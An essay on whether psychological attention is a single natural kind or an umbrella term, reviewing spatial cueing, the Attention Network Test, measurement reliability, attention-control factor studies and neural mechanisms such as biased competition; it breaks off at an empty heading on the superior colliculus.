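# Is attention one natural kind or an umbrella term?

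## What is in dispute when people ask whether attention is one thing?

In ordinary speech, attention means concentrating on one thing and ignoring others. In psychology, it is a standard textbook heading and a large field of research, with experiments on adults, infants, monkeys, birds and bees. Researchers disagree about whether it is a single thing. Some hold that one account fits every case of attention. Others think the word covers several different abilities, and a few want psychologists to stop using it.

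Three cases show how the disagreement arises. A guest at a noisy party listens to one voice and lets the other conversations fade. A sentry on a night watch stays alert for hours although nothing happens. A volunteer in a laboratory sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink color despite a strong pull to read the word (the Stroop test). English speakers would say all three are paying attention. But the guest is selecting one voice from several, while the sentry has nothing to select from yet. The volunteer is already looking at the right object but has to choose between the two answers it suggests.

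The psychologist Michael Posner and several collaborators gave these abilities separate names. Orienting is the selection of information from the senses. Alerting is reaching and maintaining a state of high sensitivity to incoming stimuli. Executive attention is the resolution of conflict among thoughts, feelings and responses. In *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism*, the philosopher Henry Taylor relies on the last two definitions to argue that psychologists work with several concepts of attention.

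"Every one knows what attention is," wrote William James in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. He defined it as the mind's taking possession, "in clear and vivid form", of one out of several possible objects or trains of thought, and said it involves withdrawing from some things to deal effectively with others. He added that attention has a real opposite, a dazed and scatterbrained state in which the eyes fix on nothing and sounds blend together. The definition fits the party guest well but the sentry badly, because the sentry has no object yet to take possession of. Yet a sentry who drifts off is a clear example of James's opposite state. James therefore joins selecting with being alert, without arguing that they belong together.

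In *Visual attention*, a review of the field, Woodman (2026) calls the definition both misleading and accurate. Its appeal to what everyone knows is misleading because readers may think that attention researchers study alertness, whereas most cognitive scientists who work on attention study selection.

Doubts about the whole notion are older than James's book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, the philosopher F. H. Bradley asked in 1886 whether there is any special activity of attention. Ten years later the psychologist Karl Groos, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on attention, complained that attempts to define it "diverge in the most disturbing manner". Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) gave the bluntest reply to James in *No one knows what attention is*, arguing that the word has too many meanings to be worth keeping. The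 Vision Sciences Society's 2024 annual meeting included a symposium, *Attention*, that addressed whether the field is in crisis. These doubts have not slowed the research. Woodman counted 4,925 papers with "attention" in the title or abstract published in 2000, and 12,877 in 2025.

### Spatial cueing

Arguments on every side draw on one kind of experiment, which Posner developed in the 1970s. A participant keeps looking at a mark in the middle of a screen. A cue appears, such as an arrow pointing left or right. After a delay, a target appears on one side, and the participant presses a key on seeing it. The target appears on the side the arrow pointed to on valid trials, and on the other side on invalid trials. *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) reports an experiment in which the delay was one second and the cue was right 80% of the time. The experiment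 also included neutral trials, on which the cue gave no hint and the target was equally likely to appear on either side.

People responded fastest after a valid cue, more slowly after a neutral one and most slowly after an invalid one. Experimenters can use the neutral trials to split the difference between valid and invalid trials into a speed-up from correct cues and a slowdown from wrong ones. For example, if someone took 240 milliseconds on valid trials, 260 on neutral trials and 290 on invalid ones, the speed-up would be 20 milliseconds, the slowdown 30 and the whole cueing effect 50. Some experimenters report only the whole effect. In *The reliability paradox*, participants saw an arrow, waited between 300 and 600 milliseconds for an X and pressed the space bar. Of the 640 trials, 128 were invalid, and the measure of interest was the difference in response time between valid and invalid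 trials.

Neither eye movements nor hand preparation explains the result. Participants moved their eyes by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not change the result. They used a single key for both sides, so the cue could not have readied one hand over the other. That leaves some change inside the participant, which psychologists call a shift of covert attention, meaning attention that moves while the eyes stay still. Experimenters infer this shift from reaction times and do not observe it directly.

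The shift also seems to take some effort. In a further experiment, Posner and colleagues told six volunteers which of four places was the likely one, either before every trial or only once, at the start of a block of trials. When they were cued on every trial, the volunteers responded faster at the likely place and slower elsewhere. When they were told only once, they were still slower elsewhere but no longer faster at the likely place, and the same thing happened with twelve more people. The researchers' explanation is that people tend not to keep their attention on the expected place unless something prompts them each time.

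The position of the cue matters too. An arrow at the centre is a symbol that the participant has to interpret before shifting attention. A cue at the periphery, such as a box that flashes around the place itself, shifts attention sooner and more reflexively. Its effect can then reverse. In many experiments, people respond more slowly at the cued place than elsewhere from about 300 milliseconds after the flash. Psychologists call this pattern inhibition of return, and central cues do not produce it. Some researchers concluded that the two cues engage two kinds of attention, an endogenous kind directed from within and an exogenous kind triggered by outside events. Woodman reads recent studies of brain activity and behaviour as pointing to one mechanism with different timing, but considers the question unsettled. Researchers therefore disagree about whether attention is one thing even within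 a single laboratory task.

### What a natural kind is

One way to sharpen the dispute is to ask whether attention is a natural kind, a category whose members share enough causal structure that researchers can expect what they learn from some members to hold for the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on natural kinds contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with the category of round and green things, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who has studied a few hurricanes can say a good deal about the next one, but can't learn about tennis balls by studying the apples, because membership in that category guarantees only that a thing is round and green.

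The word "natural" is slightly misleading here, since many philosophers count some artefacts and social phenomena, such as canoes and money, as natural kinds. The members of a kind also need not all share one essential property, and many philosophers of science accept a loose cluster of properties held together by causes. Philosophers disagree about how much the members must share and whether that must include a common mechanism.

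Under this definition, whether attention is a natural kind affects what researchers can infer from an experiment. Suppose a drug shrinks the spatial cueing effect. If attention is a natural kind, and cueing is a fair sample of it, researchers have some reason to expect the drug to affect the sentry's alertness and the volunteer's struggle with the coloured word. If orienting is a natural kind and attention is not, the cueing result gives them no such reason, and they would have to run the other experiments to find out.

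Researchers also can't settle the matter by picking a test. If a critic doubts that the Stroop test measures attention, they might reply that attention is simply whatever the Stroop test measures. According to the encyclopedia entry, that reply makes the claim that the test measures attention empty. To check the test, researchers need to know properties of attention other than its producing scores on that test, and a natural kind would supply those properties.

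Even if attention as a whole is not a natural kind, narrower categories within it could be. Some philosophers deny that memory as a whole is a natural kind but think episodic memory (memory of particular past events) may be one. Someone could take the same view of attention and orienting.

### Four questions that can have different answers

Writers on attention often slide between four questions:

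- Does attention exist?
- Does the word "attention" have one meaning?
- Do the instances of attention form a natural kind?
- Should scientists keep the term?

A person who says that attention exists is committed only to the view that people follow one voice among many and stay alert on sentry duty. The two may or may not have anything in common.

A term can have one precise meaning without picking out a natural kind. The philosopher Paul Griffiths gives the example of objects beyond the orbit of the moon. These objects exist, and it is clear which objects belong to the category. But Jupiter, a comet and a distant star do not form a natural kind, and an astronomer who studies Jupiter learns nothing about the star from the fact that both are farther away than the moon. Taylor applies Griffiths's example to attention. A philosopher could find conditions met by all cases of attention and nothing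 else, and attention might still not be a natural kind.

The same example shows that a term can have a clear meaning without being useful in scientific theories. The phrase "objects beyond the moon's orbit" is clear, but modern astronomers do not build theories about those objects as a group. A term can also remain useful when it has several meanings. Biologists still use the word "species", although they have several concepts of it, which sort organisms by ancestry, interbreeding or ecological niche.

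Griffiths argued that the word "emotion" should be dropped because emotion is not a natural kind, and Edouard Machery, another philosopher, argued the same about "concept". This reasoning needs the extra premise that a science has no use for a term whose instances are too varied to form a kind. That premise is not obvious, since toxicologists find "poison" useful although cyanide and lead harm the body in quite different ways. Whether "attention" is useful in a comparable way needs a separate argument.

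The debate includes five distinct positions. Monism is the view that one account covers all and only cases of attention. Conceptual pluralism is the view that the sciences use several distinct concepts of attention and that no overarching concept is scientifically useful. Natural-kind pluralism is the view that the things called attention are too varied to form one natural kind. Conceptual eliminativists want science to stop using the term or concept, and entity eliminativists deny that attention exists. In the table, "open" means that the position alone does not settle the answer.

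| Position | Does attention exist? | One meaning? | One natural kind? | Keep the term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monism | Yes | Yes, at the most general level | Open | Open, usually yes |
| Conceptual pluralism | Yes | No | Open | Open, often yes |
| Natural-kind pluralism | Yes | Open | No | Open |
| Conceptual eliminativism | Open, usually yes | Open, usually no | Open, usually no | No |
| Entity eliminativism | No | Open | No | Open, usually no |

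Monism and conceptual pluralism are incompatible, though a monist can accept that psychologists use many narrower concepts as long as a general concept covers them, the way "shape" covers "triangle" and "circle". But a person can consistently hold both monism and natural-kind pluralism, as the example of the objects beyond the moon shows.

This makes it hard to tell whether some writers really disagree. Taylor observes that almost all philosophers who work on attention want a unified theory of it, while the psychologist Marisa Carrasco reports a consensus in the field that attention "is not a unitary construct". Taylor takes the contrast as a sign that philosophers have lost touch with psychological practice. That may be right, but Carrasco's remark, taken alone, could be about the meaning of the word or about the variety of the processes behind it, and a monist could agree that the processes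 vary.

Hommel and colleagues are conceptual eliminativists, because they want to drop "attention" as the label for a specific functional or neural system. They accept that people and animals process some things in preference to others, but they regard that selectivity as a by-product of the way sensing and acting evolved together. They want research to start from the mechanisms that produce it.

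### What needs explaining and what explains it

Pure entity eliminativism is rarer than the slogans suggest. The psychologist Alan Allport wrote in 1993 that "qua causal mechanism, there can be no such thing as attention". The phrase "qua causal mechanism" restricts his claim to attention as what philosophers of science call an explanans, a thing that does the explaining. This leaves room for attention as an explanandum, a thing to be explained, which people really do and psychologists ought to account for.

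Spatial cueing shows how easily a name for an effect can be confused with its cause. Researchers might say that a participant responded faster on the left because the participant was attending to the left, then cite the faster response as evidence of that attention. If "attention" is only a name for the speed advantage, it cannot also be the cause, and the explanation is empty. Hommel and colleagues think that much attention research risks this circularity.

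Posner and colleagues tested whether cues help people detect a signal through a special attentional system, or simply because any information about a coming signal helps. Twelve volunteers pressed a key as soon as any letter appeared to the left or right of centre. Sometimes an arrow showed where the letter would probably appear, and sometimes a sample letter showed which letter it would probably be. Knowing the likely place sped up detection, but knowing the likely letter did not. People also had little ability to prepare for two separated places at once. Both results are what one would expect if a person directs a limited mechanism to a region of space, and neither follows from the mere fact that valid cues help. This is some evidence that such a mechanism causes the effect, at least in this task, but it gives no reason to think that the same mechanism keeps a sentry alert on watch.

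The question of whether attention is a natural kind can be about its effects or about their causes. A single mechanism might underlie performances that look nothing alike. Several mechanisms might also produce the same speed advantage, as researchers believe when they assign central and peripheral cues to different kinds of attention.

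## How different are the abilities that psychologists call attention?

To support their claim that "attention" has too many meanings, Hommel and colleagues collected eleven abilities that writers attribute to attention in introductory textbooks and on the internet. The table gives their labels. Its last column uses the distinction that the psychologists Chun, Golomb and Turk-Browne draw between external attention, which operates on information from the senses, and internal attention, which operates on information from the mind itself, such as memories, task rules and possible responses.

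| Label | What the person does | External or internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | Selects outside events for further processing | External |
| Selective attention | Ignores misleading information or an irrelevant place | Mostly external |
| Involuntary attention | Processes irrelevant information | Either |
| Feature integration | Combines information about one event, within or across the senses | External |
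| Spatial attention | Favours events at a particular place | External |
| Visual search | Looks systematically for a target | External |
| Divided attention | Performs several tasks at once | Both |
| Selective attention for action | Controls where the eyes move | Both |
| Goal-centred attention | Puts one goal ahead of others | Internal |
| Object-centred attention | Puts one object, memory or conscious representation ahead of others | Either |
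| Sustained attention | Stores information for later use and concentrates on a possible event over some time | Unclear |

The eleven labels may not name eleven separate abilities. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd searches, ignores strangers and favours the corner where the friend usually waits, so this fits at least three rows. Hommel and colleagues nevertheless think a single set of mechanisms is highly unlikely to explain all the abilities. They add that behavioural and neural evidence shows most of them can be dissociated, meaning that one can change while another stays the same.

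### Three ways to sort the varieties

Chun, Golomb and Turk-Browne sort attention by its target into external attention, which is directed at what we perceive, and internal attention, which is directed at contents of the mind such as memories. This is a convenient way to organise a large field, but a single process could handle both kinds of target. In one memory experiment, participants see several objects, and about a second after the objects disappear, a cue marks where one of them had been. People remember that object better than they do without a cue, much as they respond faster at a cued place on a screen. The classification counts the first effect as internal attention, because the object now exists only in memory, and the second as external.

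In *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy*, Kaldas (2022) classified uses of the word "attention" by the method of Samuel Johnson's dictionary. He gathered examples, mainly from philosophy and psychology, and grouped those that shared essential features. Behavioural definitions identify attention by what an observer can measure. Phenomenal definitions identify it by what the experience is like, such as how vivid it is. Mechanistic definitions identify it by parts of the brain, by what those parts do, or by how they are organised. Most of the abilities in the table fit the mechanistic definitions based on what the parts do.

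Kaldas warns that a single use of the word "attention" usually fits several entries in the scheme. For example, a guest who follows one voice at a party may both hear it vividly and filter out the others, so one act of listening fits two entries. We therefore can't work out how many abilities there are by counting entries. The same label can also mean different things in different schemes. Kaldas uses "alerting" for the moment when a person finds a target, but Posner and his collaborators use it for a state of readiness, which is closer to what Kaldas calls "vigilance".

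To work out how many distinct abilities there are, researchers can measure several supposed abilities in the same people and see whether those who are good at one are also good at the others.

### The Attention Network Test

Hommel and colleagues cite *Testing the Efficiency and Independence of Attentional Networks* (Fan, McCandliss and colleagues, 2002) as an example of the evidence for dissociation. The paper introduced a half-hour test of alerting, orienting and executive attention. The test covers only part of the list of eleven, but it has become a standard tool, and Taylor draws on it to argue that psychologists have several concepts of attention.

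The participant looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A row of five symbols appears just above or below it, and the participant presses a key to report whether the middle symbol, an arrow, points left or right. The symbols on either side, called flankers, may be arrows pointing the same way as the middle one (congruent), arrows pointing the opposite way (incongruent) or plain lines (neutral).

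Before the row appears, the participant gets one of four kinds of warning:

- **No cue:** nothing appears except the cross.
- **Centre cue:** an asterisk appears at the cross.
- **Double cue:** asterisks appear at both places where the row might come.
- **Spatial cue:** an asterisk appears at the place where the row will come. This cue is always right.

The asterisks last for 100 milliseconds, and the row follows 400 milliseconds after they vanish. Three subtractions between average response times then give the scores:

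- **Alerting** = no cue − double cue. The double cue tells people that the row is coming but not where.
- **Orienting** = centre cue − spatial cue. Both cues give a warning, but only the spatial cue gives the place.
- **Executive** = incongruent − congruent. The difference is the time that conflicting arrows cost.

In an invented example, someone averages 610 milliseconds with no cue, 560 with a double cue, 555 with a centre cue and 515 with a spatial cue. The alerting score is 610 − 560 = 50 milliseconds, and the orienting score is 555 − 515 = 40 milliseconds. If the same person averages 515 milliseconds on congruent trials and 605 on incongruent ones, the executive score is 605 − 515 = 90 milliseconds.

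A higher score does not always mean better performance. A high executive score means a person handles conflicting information badly. A high alerting score is ambiguous, because it could come from making good use of warnings or from losing focus when there are none.

Fan and colleagues tested 40 adults aged 20 to 44, who each took the test twice in one day, with 288 scored trials each time. The average scores were 47 milliseconds for alerting, 51 for orienting and 84 for executive attention. Alerting and orienting correlated at 0.08, alerting and executive attention at 0.05, and orienting and executive attention at −0.12. None was statistically significant. How much a person gained from a warning barely predicted how much conflicting arrows slowed them. The researchers concluded that the three scores reflect unrelated abilities.

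### Noisy scores hide correlations

That conclusion depends on how consistently the test measures each person. If people's alerting scores can change from 60 milliseconds in the morning to 20 in the afternoon, the scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists call this consistency reliability, and measure it from 0 (all random error) to 1 (no random error). Fan and colleagues estimated it by correlating people's scores in the two sessions, and found 0.52 for alerting, 0.61 for orienting and 0.77 for executive attention.

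Later reliability estimates were lower for all but the executive score. In *Appraising the ANT*, MacLeod, Lawrence and colleagues (2010) combined data from 15 studies and 1,129 healthy people. They split each person's trials into halves, correlated the halves and adjusted for the shorter length of each half. Reliability was 0.38 for alerting, 0.55 for orienting and 0.81 for executive attention.

Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula for this effect, known as attenuation, is:

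observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If two abilities truly correlate at 0.5 and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.18, or about 0.21. In a small sample, a researcher could easily mistake that for no relationship.

The same reasoning limits what the 2002 study can show. Averaging two sessions raises the reliability of the scores to roughly 0.68 for alerting and 0.76 for orienting. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an expected observed correlation of about 0.36. Fan and colleagues observed 0.08, but with only 40 people, that is compatible with a correlation between about −0.24 and 0.38. Correcting the upper figure for unreliability gives 0.53. The study is therefore good evidence that alerting and orienting scores do not measure nearly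 the same thing, but it can't rule out a moderate correlation.

With larger samples, MacLeod and colleagues did find several significant correlations between the scores, and they concluded that the test does not measure the three networks independently. In *Repeated measurement of the components of attention*, Ishigami and Klein (2010) gave ten young adults two versions of the test on ten occasions, and reliability rose to respectable levels as the data accumulated. In the original version, the correlation between alerting and orienting response-time scores was −0.13 after one session and 0.55 over all ten. With ten people even 0.55 is not significant, so their study is better evidence about how to measure the abilities than about how they are related.

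### The three abilities affect one another

Besides correlating people's scores, researchers can test whether a change meant to affect one ability alters the measure of another. In the averages that Fan and colleagues published in 2002, incongruent arrows slowed people by 75 milliseconds when there was no cue. A centre or double cue, which warned people only that the arrows were coming, made the conflict harder to deal with and raised the delay to 95 milliseconds. A spatial cue, which also showed where the arrows would appear, made it easier than having no cue and lowered the delay to 69 milliseconds.

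The alerting score also depends on the flankers. It was 51 milliseconds on congruent trials and only 31 on incongruent ones, a sizeable difference that can't be seen in the published average of 47. Fan and colleagues suggested that people who are less alert answer more slowly, which gives them more time to settle the conflict. They also reported that seven-year-olds who took a version with fish instead of arrows showed no such interaction. However, MacLeod and colleagues found a significant interaction in all 15 of their studies, so the adult result was not an accident of one sample.

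The original test uses the same set of cues to measure alerting and orienting, so it can't show whether the two affect each other. Callejas and colleagues therefore used a tone as the warning and a separate visual cue to indicate location. Ishigami and Klein report that every pair of abilities then interacted. The tone worsened conflict, a valid cue reduced it, and the tone made orienting more effective. Fan, Gu and colleagues (2009), in *Testing the behavioral interaction and integration of attentional networks*, added cues that were sometimes wrong and tested 30 adults. Valid cues helped people overcome conflict, and invalid cues hindered them.

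Interactions like these refute the claim that the three abilities work independently, but they do not show that there is only one ability, because separate things can affect each other. A car's engine and brakes are separate parts, yet the speed the engine produces affects how long the brakes take to stop the car.

### Is "attention control" a single ability?

The executive score is also part of a larger dispute about whether people differ in a general ability to control attention. Randall Engle, Michael Kane and their collaborators proposed that they do, and that this ability explains differences in fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. If they are right, people who resist distraction well in the Stroop test should also do so in the flanker task and many other tasks.

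Psychologists test this idea with factor analysis. They give many tasks to the same people and ask whether a few hypothetical common sources, called factors, could account for the correlations between the scores. A task's loading is its correlation with a factor, and its square is the share of the differences in people's scores on that task that the factor accounts for.

The evidence appears to favour a general ability. Researchers pooled 90 independent samples, with more than 23,000 participants, and found that 84.4% of earlier studies supported a coherent attention-control factor. People who scored higher on this factor also tended to have better working memory and fluid intelligence. Tasks had an average loading of 0.51 on the factor, so it accounts for about a quarter of the differences in people's scores on a typical task. The rest comes from random error and from whatever is specific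 to each task.

Other broad comparisons suggest attention is less unified. According to Kaldas, a review by Rosenberg and colleagues reported that visual search, tracking and visual short-term memory vary together across people, which may point to a common attention factor. But spatial orienting, the capture of attention by distractors and inhibition of return vary separately. People who can concentrate for a long time are not necessarily good at doing several things at once.

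Even sustained attention, which is a single row in the table, is hard to measure consistently. Researchers measure lapses by asking people whether their minds have wandered or by looking for erratic performance. Welhaf and Kane found that factors based on these two methods shared only about 10% of their variance. This weak overlap doesn't necessarily mean that there are two abilities, since people may misreport their lapses and performance can fluctuate for other reasons.

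Researchers dispute whether the general factor exists. A 2018 study by Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer became a standard citation for weak correlations between the tasks. Later that year, a workshop addressed whether an attentional-control construct exists and how to measure it reliably, after which von Bastian, Brewer and colleagues (2020) wrote a joint paper. Cole, Mashburn and colleagues set out two rival explanations for weak correlations like these. Either there is no general ability, or the tasks measure it too poorly for the correlations to appear.

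Bad measurement is a serious possibility. Most scores are differences between two response times, and people can trade speed for accuracy. A cautious person may slow down a lot under conflict but make few errors, while a hasty person may slow down little but make many, even if both handle conflict equally well. Hedge, Powell and colleagues, in *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, found that the slowing and the extra errors correlate weakly, and used simulations to show how models of decision-making can produce that pattern.

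In 2025, Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer tested whether random error and differences in how people balance speed and accuracy could explain the difficulty of finding a general factor of attentional control. They reanalysed the 2018 data with a model that allowed for both, still found no general factor, and concluded that neither problem explains the difficulty, according to the Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention*. In the same year, however, Moretti and colleagues reported that a new way of scoring common tasks made them more reliable and made their results agree more closely, as Cole and colleagues note. The question was still open in 2026, when Schaefer and Schubert called attentional control a central yet debated construct in *Modeling Common Cognitive Processes Across Flanker Tasks*.

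### What "attention control" means

Part of the trouble is that "attention" has two meanings. In *The Meaning of Attention Control* (2024), the psychologist Klaus Oberauer, one of the sceptics, points out that some definitions treat attention as the thing a person controls, as when someone keeps listening to one voice. Others treat it as the controller, a kind of supervisor that manages thoughts and actions. Oberauer objects that the supervisor explains little, because a theory must still explain how the supervisor works. Splitting it into one supervisor for inhibition and another for coordinating tasks only leaves more supervisors to explain.

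Oberauer finds that in computational models that spell out how control works, control consists of selecting the stimuli, memories, rules and actions that suit the person's current goal. The models contain no supervisor. Since Oberauer defines attention as the selection of mental representations for priority in processing, attention as selection and attention as control largely converge. On this account, good attention control means that the current goal strongly influences selection compared with distractors.

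This definition separates control from general efficiency. Oberauer imagines three people who take in information from a target and from a distractor at different rates. Anna's rates are 2 for the target and 1 for the distractor, Ben's are 2 and 0.5, and Carla's are 3 and 1.5. Carla responds fastest when a target appears alone. But Ben has the best control, because his target rate is four times his distractor rate, while Anna's and Carla's are only twice theirs.

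This distinction matters for the factor studies because some researchers, frustrated by unreliable difference scores, now use overall performance on tasks that require control. Carla would do well on such a measure even though her control is no better than Anna's. If fast processing improves scores on many tasks, those scores will correlate and yield a factor that may have little to do with attention. In one analysis of executive-function tasks, the common factor reflected only how fast people took in information.

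Oberauer simulated 1,000 people to compare two ways of measuring control, using either the score on a demanding task alone or the difference between that score and the score on an easy version. Performance on the demanding task depended on control, other abilities and chance, while performance on the easy version did not depend on control. The demanding task's score correlated at 0.41 with control and 0.82 with the other abilities. The difference score correlated at 0.57 with control and not at all with the other abilities. The difference score's advantage shrinks if the easy task also requires control, and disappears if both tasks require it equally.

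Difference scores can be unreliable even when the scores they are calculated from are reliable. Suppose that a demanding and an easy version of a task each have a reliability of 0.95, that scores vary equally on both, and that the two versions correlate at 0.90. The reliability of the difference is then (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between people, because both versions share them, but it doesn't remove the measurement error. Healthy adults are also usually so good at ignoring irrelevant things that there is little variation to measure. Oberauer proposes building tasks with stronger distractors, so that differences in control make up more of the score.

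The sceptics' result is therefore less decisive than it seems. Even a statistical model that allows for random error can't make up for tasks that produce hardly any differences between people. The favourable results are also hard to interpret until researchers show that the common factor is more than general speed or ability. The evidence so far doesn't support a strong general power of attention control, but it doesn't justify confidently denying that one exists.

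### From scores to abilities

Even with better tests, correlations between people would be only an indirect guide to what happens inside each person. If every house in a street receives the same steady voltage, differences between houses in the brightness of the hall lamp and the kitchen lamp come from the bulbs. The two may then be uncorrelated, although one supply powers both lamps in each house. Alerting and orienting scores could likewise be uncorrelated even if both abilities depend on a common process, provided that process hardly varies between healthy adults. The Attention Network Test also calculates its scores by subtracting one condition from another, which would cancel any process that contributes equally to both.

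Two tasks can also correlate when they measure different abilities, just as arm length correlates with leg length. Scores on search and tracking tasks could rise and fall together because of general health, motivation or practice with computers. The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. A study that uses only Stroop and flanker tasks can't detect a separate ability to stay alert on a night watch.

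Experiments that change one ability provide more direct evidence. Ishigami and Klein describe a study by Tang and colleagues, who randomly assigned 80 university students to five sessions of either meditation training or information about relaxation. Afterwards, the meditators had better executive scores, but the groups did not differ in alerting or orienting. This suggests that executive attention can improve without the others. But meditation may have had small effects on alerting and orienting that such noisy scores missed, or executive attention may simply be easier to train. A second treatment that improved alerting and left executive attention unchanged would greatly strengthen the case for separate abilities.

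Behavioural data can show how far researchers can generalise from one measure to another, which is part of what they need to know about a natural kind. At present, a person's alerting score poorly predicts how they will handle conflict. Behavioural data can also show that a treatment affects performance on one measure but not another, though they can't show how many mechanisms underlie that performance.

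## Do those abilities share a mechanism in the brain?

Neuroscientists look for mechanisms more directly by recording from neurons while an animal attends, or by switching off part of its brain and seeing what goes wrong. Most of the detailed evidence comes from macaque monkeys looking at simple shapes on a screen. In *Attention can be subdivided into neurobiological components corresponding to distinct behavioral effects*, Luo and Maunsell (2019) point out that moving attention changes activity in every structure examined so far whose neurons respond to particular places in a scene, except the retina. Neurons usually respond more strongly to an object when the animal attends to it. Because the changes are so widespread and similar, one mechanism may produce them all.

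### Biased competition

The best-known candidate is biased competition, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995. A visual neuron responds only to things in one part of the scene, called its receptive field. In V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway, receptive fields are large enough that one neuron can receive signals about several objects at once.

Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when a red bar appears alone and 10 times a second when a green bar appears alone. When both bars appear in its receptive field, it typically fires at some rate in between, such as 30. Neuroscientists call this competition, because each bar weakens the other's influence on the neuron. If the monkey now attends to the red bar, the rate rises towards 50, and if it attends to the green bar, the rate falls towards 10, although nothing on the screen has changed. John Reynolds, Leonardo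 Chelazzi and Desimone reported this pattern in macaques in 1999. A weighted average describes it:

response = (red weight × 50 + green weight × 10) ÷ (red weight + green weight)

With equal weights, the neuron fires at 30. If attention gives the attended bar four times the weight of the other, the neuron fires at 42 when the monkey attends to the red bar and at 18 when it attends to the green bar.

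The bias can come from the objects themselves, since bright or sudden ones have an advantage, or from elsewhere in the brain. On this theory, frontal and parietal areas hold a description of what the animal is looking for, and their signals to visual cortex favour the neurons that respond best to matching objects. An object that wins in one area also tends to win in connected areas, so much of the brain processes the same object.

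Possible answers can compete, just as objects can. In 2001 Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen used this idea to explain the Stroop test. People are so practised at reading that the word normally determines their answer, but signals from prefrontal cortex that represent the instruction to name the ink colour can strengthen the colour's pathway until the colour determines it instead. If so, the party guest and the Stroop volunteer would be using the same kind of process, the guest to select between two voices and the volunteer between two answers. The sentry is harder to explain this way, because nothing is competing yet.

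### Attention as amplification

In *Attention Is Amplification, Not Selection*, the philosophers Peter Fazekas and Bence Nanay argue that all cases of attention have amplification in common. In their view, the brain amplifies some of the signals that enter the competition between neurons, and selection is a consequence. They argue that the competition itself isn't what makes something attention, because neurons compete whether or not anyone is attending.

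A model that Reynolds and David Heeger published in 2009 shows how this could work. It divides each neuron's input by the combined input to the neurons around it, and attention multiplies some inputs before the division:

response = amplified input ÷ (constant + sum of all amplified inputs)

If two objects each supply an input of 10 and the constant is 5, the response to each is 10 ÷ (10 + 10 + 5) = 0.4. If attention triples the input from one object, the response to it rises to 30 ÷ 45, or about 0.67. This alone suppresses the response to the other object, which falls to 10 ÷ 45, or about 0.22, although its input hasn't changed.

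One objection is that amplification alone is too common to distinguish attention from other brain processes. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, a 2024 review by Xia, Chen and colleagues, reports that when a mouse starts to run, neurons in its primary visual cortex respond much more strongly to what it sees, and the mouse detects visual targets better. Experimenters can produce the same boost by stimulating the brain region that controls running, even when the stimulation is too weak to make the mouse move. Xia and colleagues think it may be reasonable to count this as a form of visual attention. Those who disagree will conclude that brains also amplify signals for purposes other than attention.

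Attention also does more than make responses stronger. Neurons fire somewhat randomly, and neighbouring neurons share part of this randomness. The shared part, known as noise correlation, is hard to remove by averaging over many neurons, and attention reduces it. In 2009 Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell concluded that this reduction accounts for most of the improvement in performance that attention brings. Fazekas and Nanay could reply that amplification causes the reduction, but they would need evidence for that.

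Other critics object that a theory of neurons is about the wrong thing, because attending is something people do, not neurons. This seems weaker to me than the empirical objections, since Fazekas and Nanay propose an account of what realises attention in the brain, and a person's attending might well consist in something neural.

### Attending to sights and selecting memories

If attention has one mechanism, it should also work on objects that are no longer visible. *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention* (Panichello and Buschman, 2021) compared selecting a remembered object with attending to a visible one in two rhesus macaques. On some trials, a monkey saw two coloured squares, one above the other, and had to remember both. After they vanished, a symbol indicated which one to report, and the monkey looked at the matching colour on a colour wheel. On other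 trials, the symbol came before the squares, so the monkey could attend to the right one from the start.

The monkeys' answers were off by an average of 51.8 degrees on the wheel when the symbol came late and 46.1 degrees when it came early. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. During the task, the experimenters recorded from 1,541 neurons in four brain areas. They trained a program, called a classifier, to predict from the neurons' firing whether the monkey was selecting the upper or the lower square. They then tested whether a classifier trained on memory trials also worked on attention trials, and vice versa.

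Panichello and Buschman trained a classifier to identify which memory a monkey was selecting from its brain activity, then tested whether it could also identify which sight the monkey was attending to. It could in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It transferred only weakly in the frontal eye fields, a nearby area involved in moving the eyes, and not significantly in parietal cortex or visual area V4. Information about which memory the monkey was selecting also appeared in prefrontal cortex first, 175 milliseconds after the symbol, compared with 335 milliseconds in V4. Panichello and Buschman suggest that prefrontal cortex contains a general controller, while other areas handle sights and memories separately.

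The overlap was modest. Across individual prefrontal neurons, preference for upper or lower on memory trials correlated at 0.09 with preference on attention trials. The study also recorded activity without disrupting it, so it can't show that both abilities depend on the shared signal.

Some results fit poorly with the simpler theories. Before the symbol appeared, prefrontal activity represented the upper and lower colours in almost unrelated formats, with a median angle of 79 degrees between them. After selection the angle was 20 degrees, so other neurons could read the chosen colour the same way wherever the square had been. Amplifying a signal would make it stronger without changing its format like this. If the two memories were competing as objects do in V4, selecting one should also have reduced the information about the other in prefrontal or parietal cortex, but it did not. Buschman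 drew a cautious conclusion in Princeton University's *Attention and working memory* (2021): "Our goal is not to overwrite the word 'attention.'"

Evidence from people suggests more overlap. *Common Neural Mechanisms Control Attention and Working Memory* (2022) used brain scans to identify which visible or remembered item a person was selecting. It reports that the two kinds of selection share patterns in visual and parietal cortex and, to a lesser extent, frontal cortex. But each point in such a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, so different cells could produce similar patterns.

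Single-neuron recordings suggest that attention and working memory may rely on largely separate neurons. Mendoza-Halliday, Xu and colleagues (*Dissociable neuronal substrates of visual feature attention and working memory*) recorded from four brain areas in macaques that were using a remembered feature to guide their attention. Most neurons either changed their activity with attention or carried the memory, but not both. This doesn't contradict Panichello and Buschman's findings, because storing a memory is different from selecting one.

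### Switching off the superior colliculus

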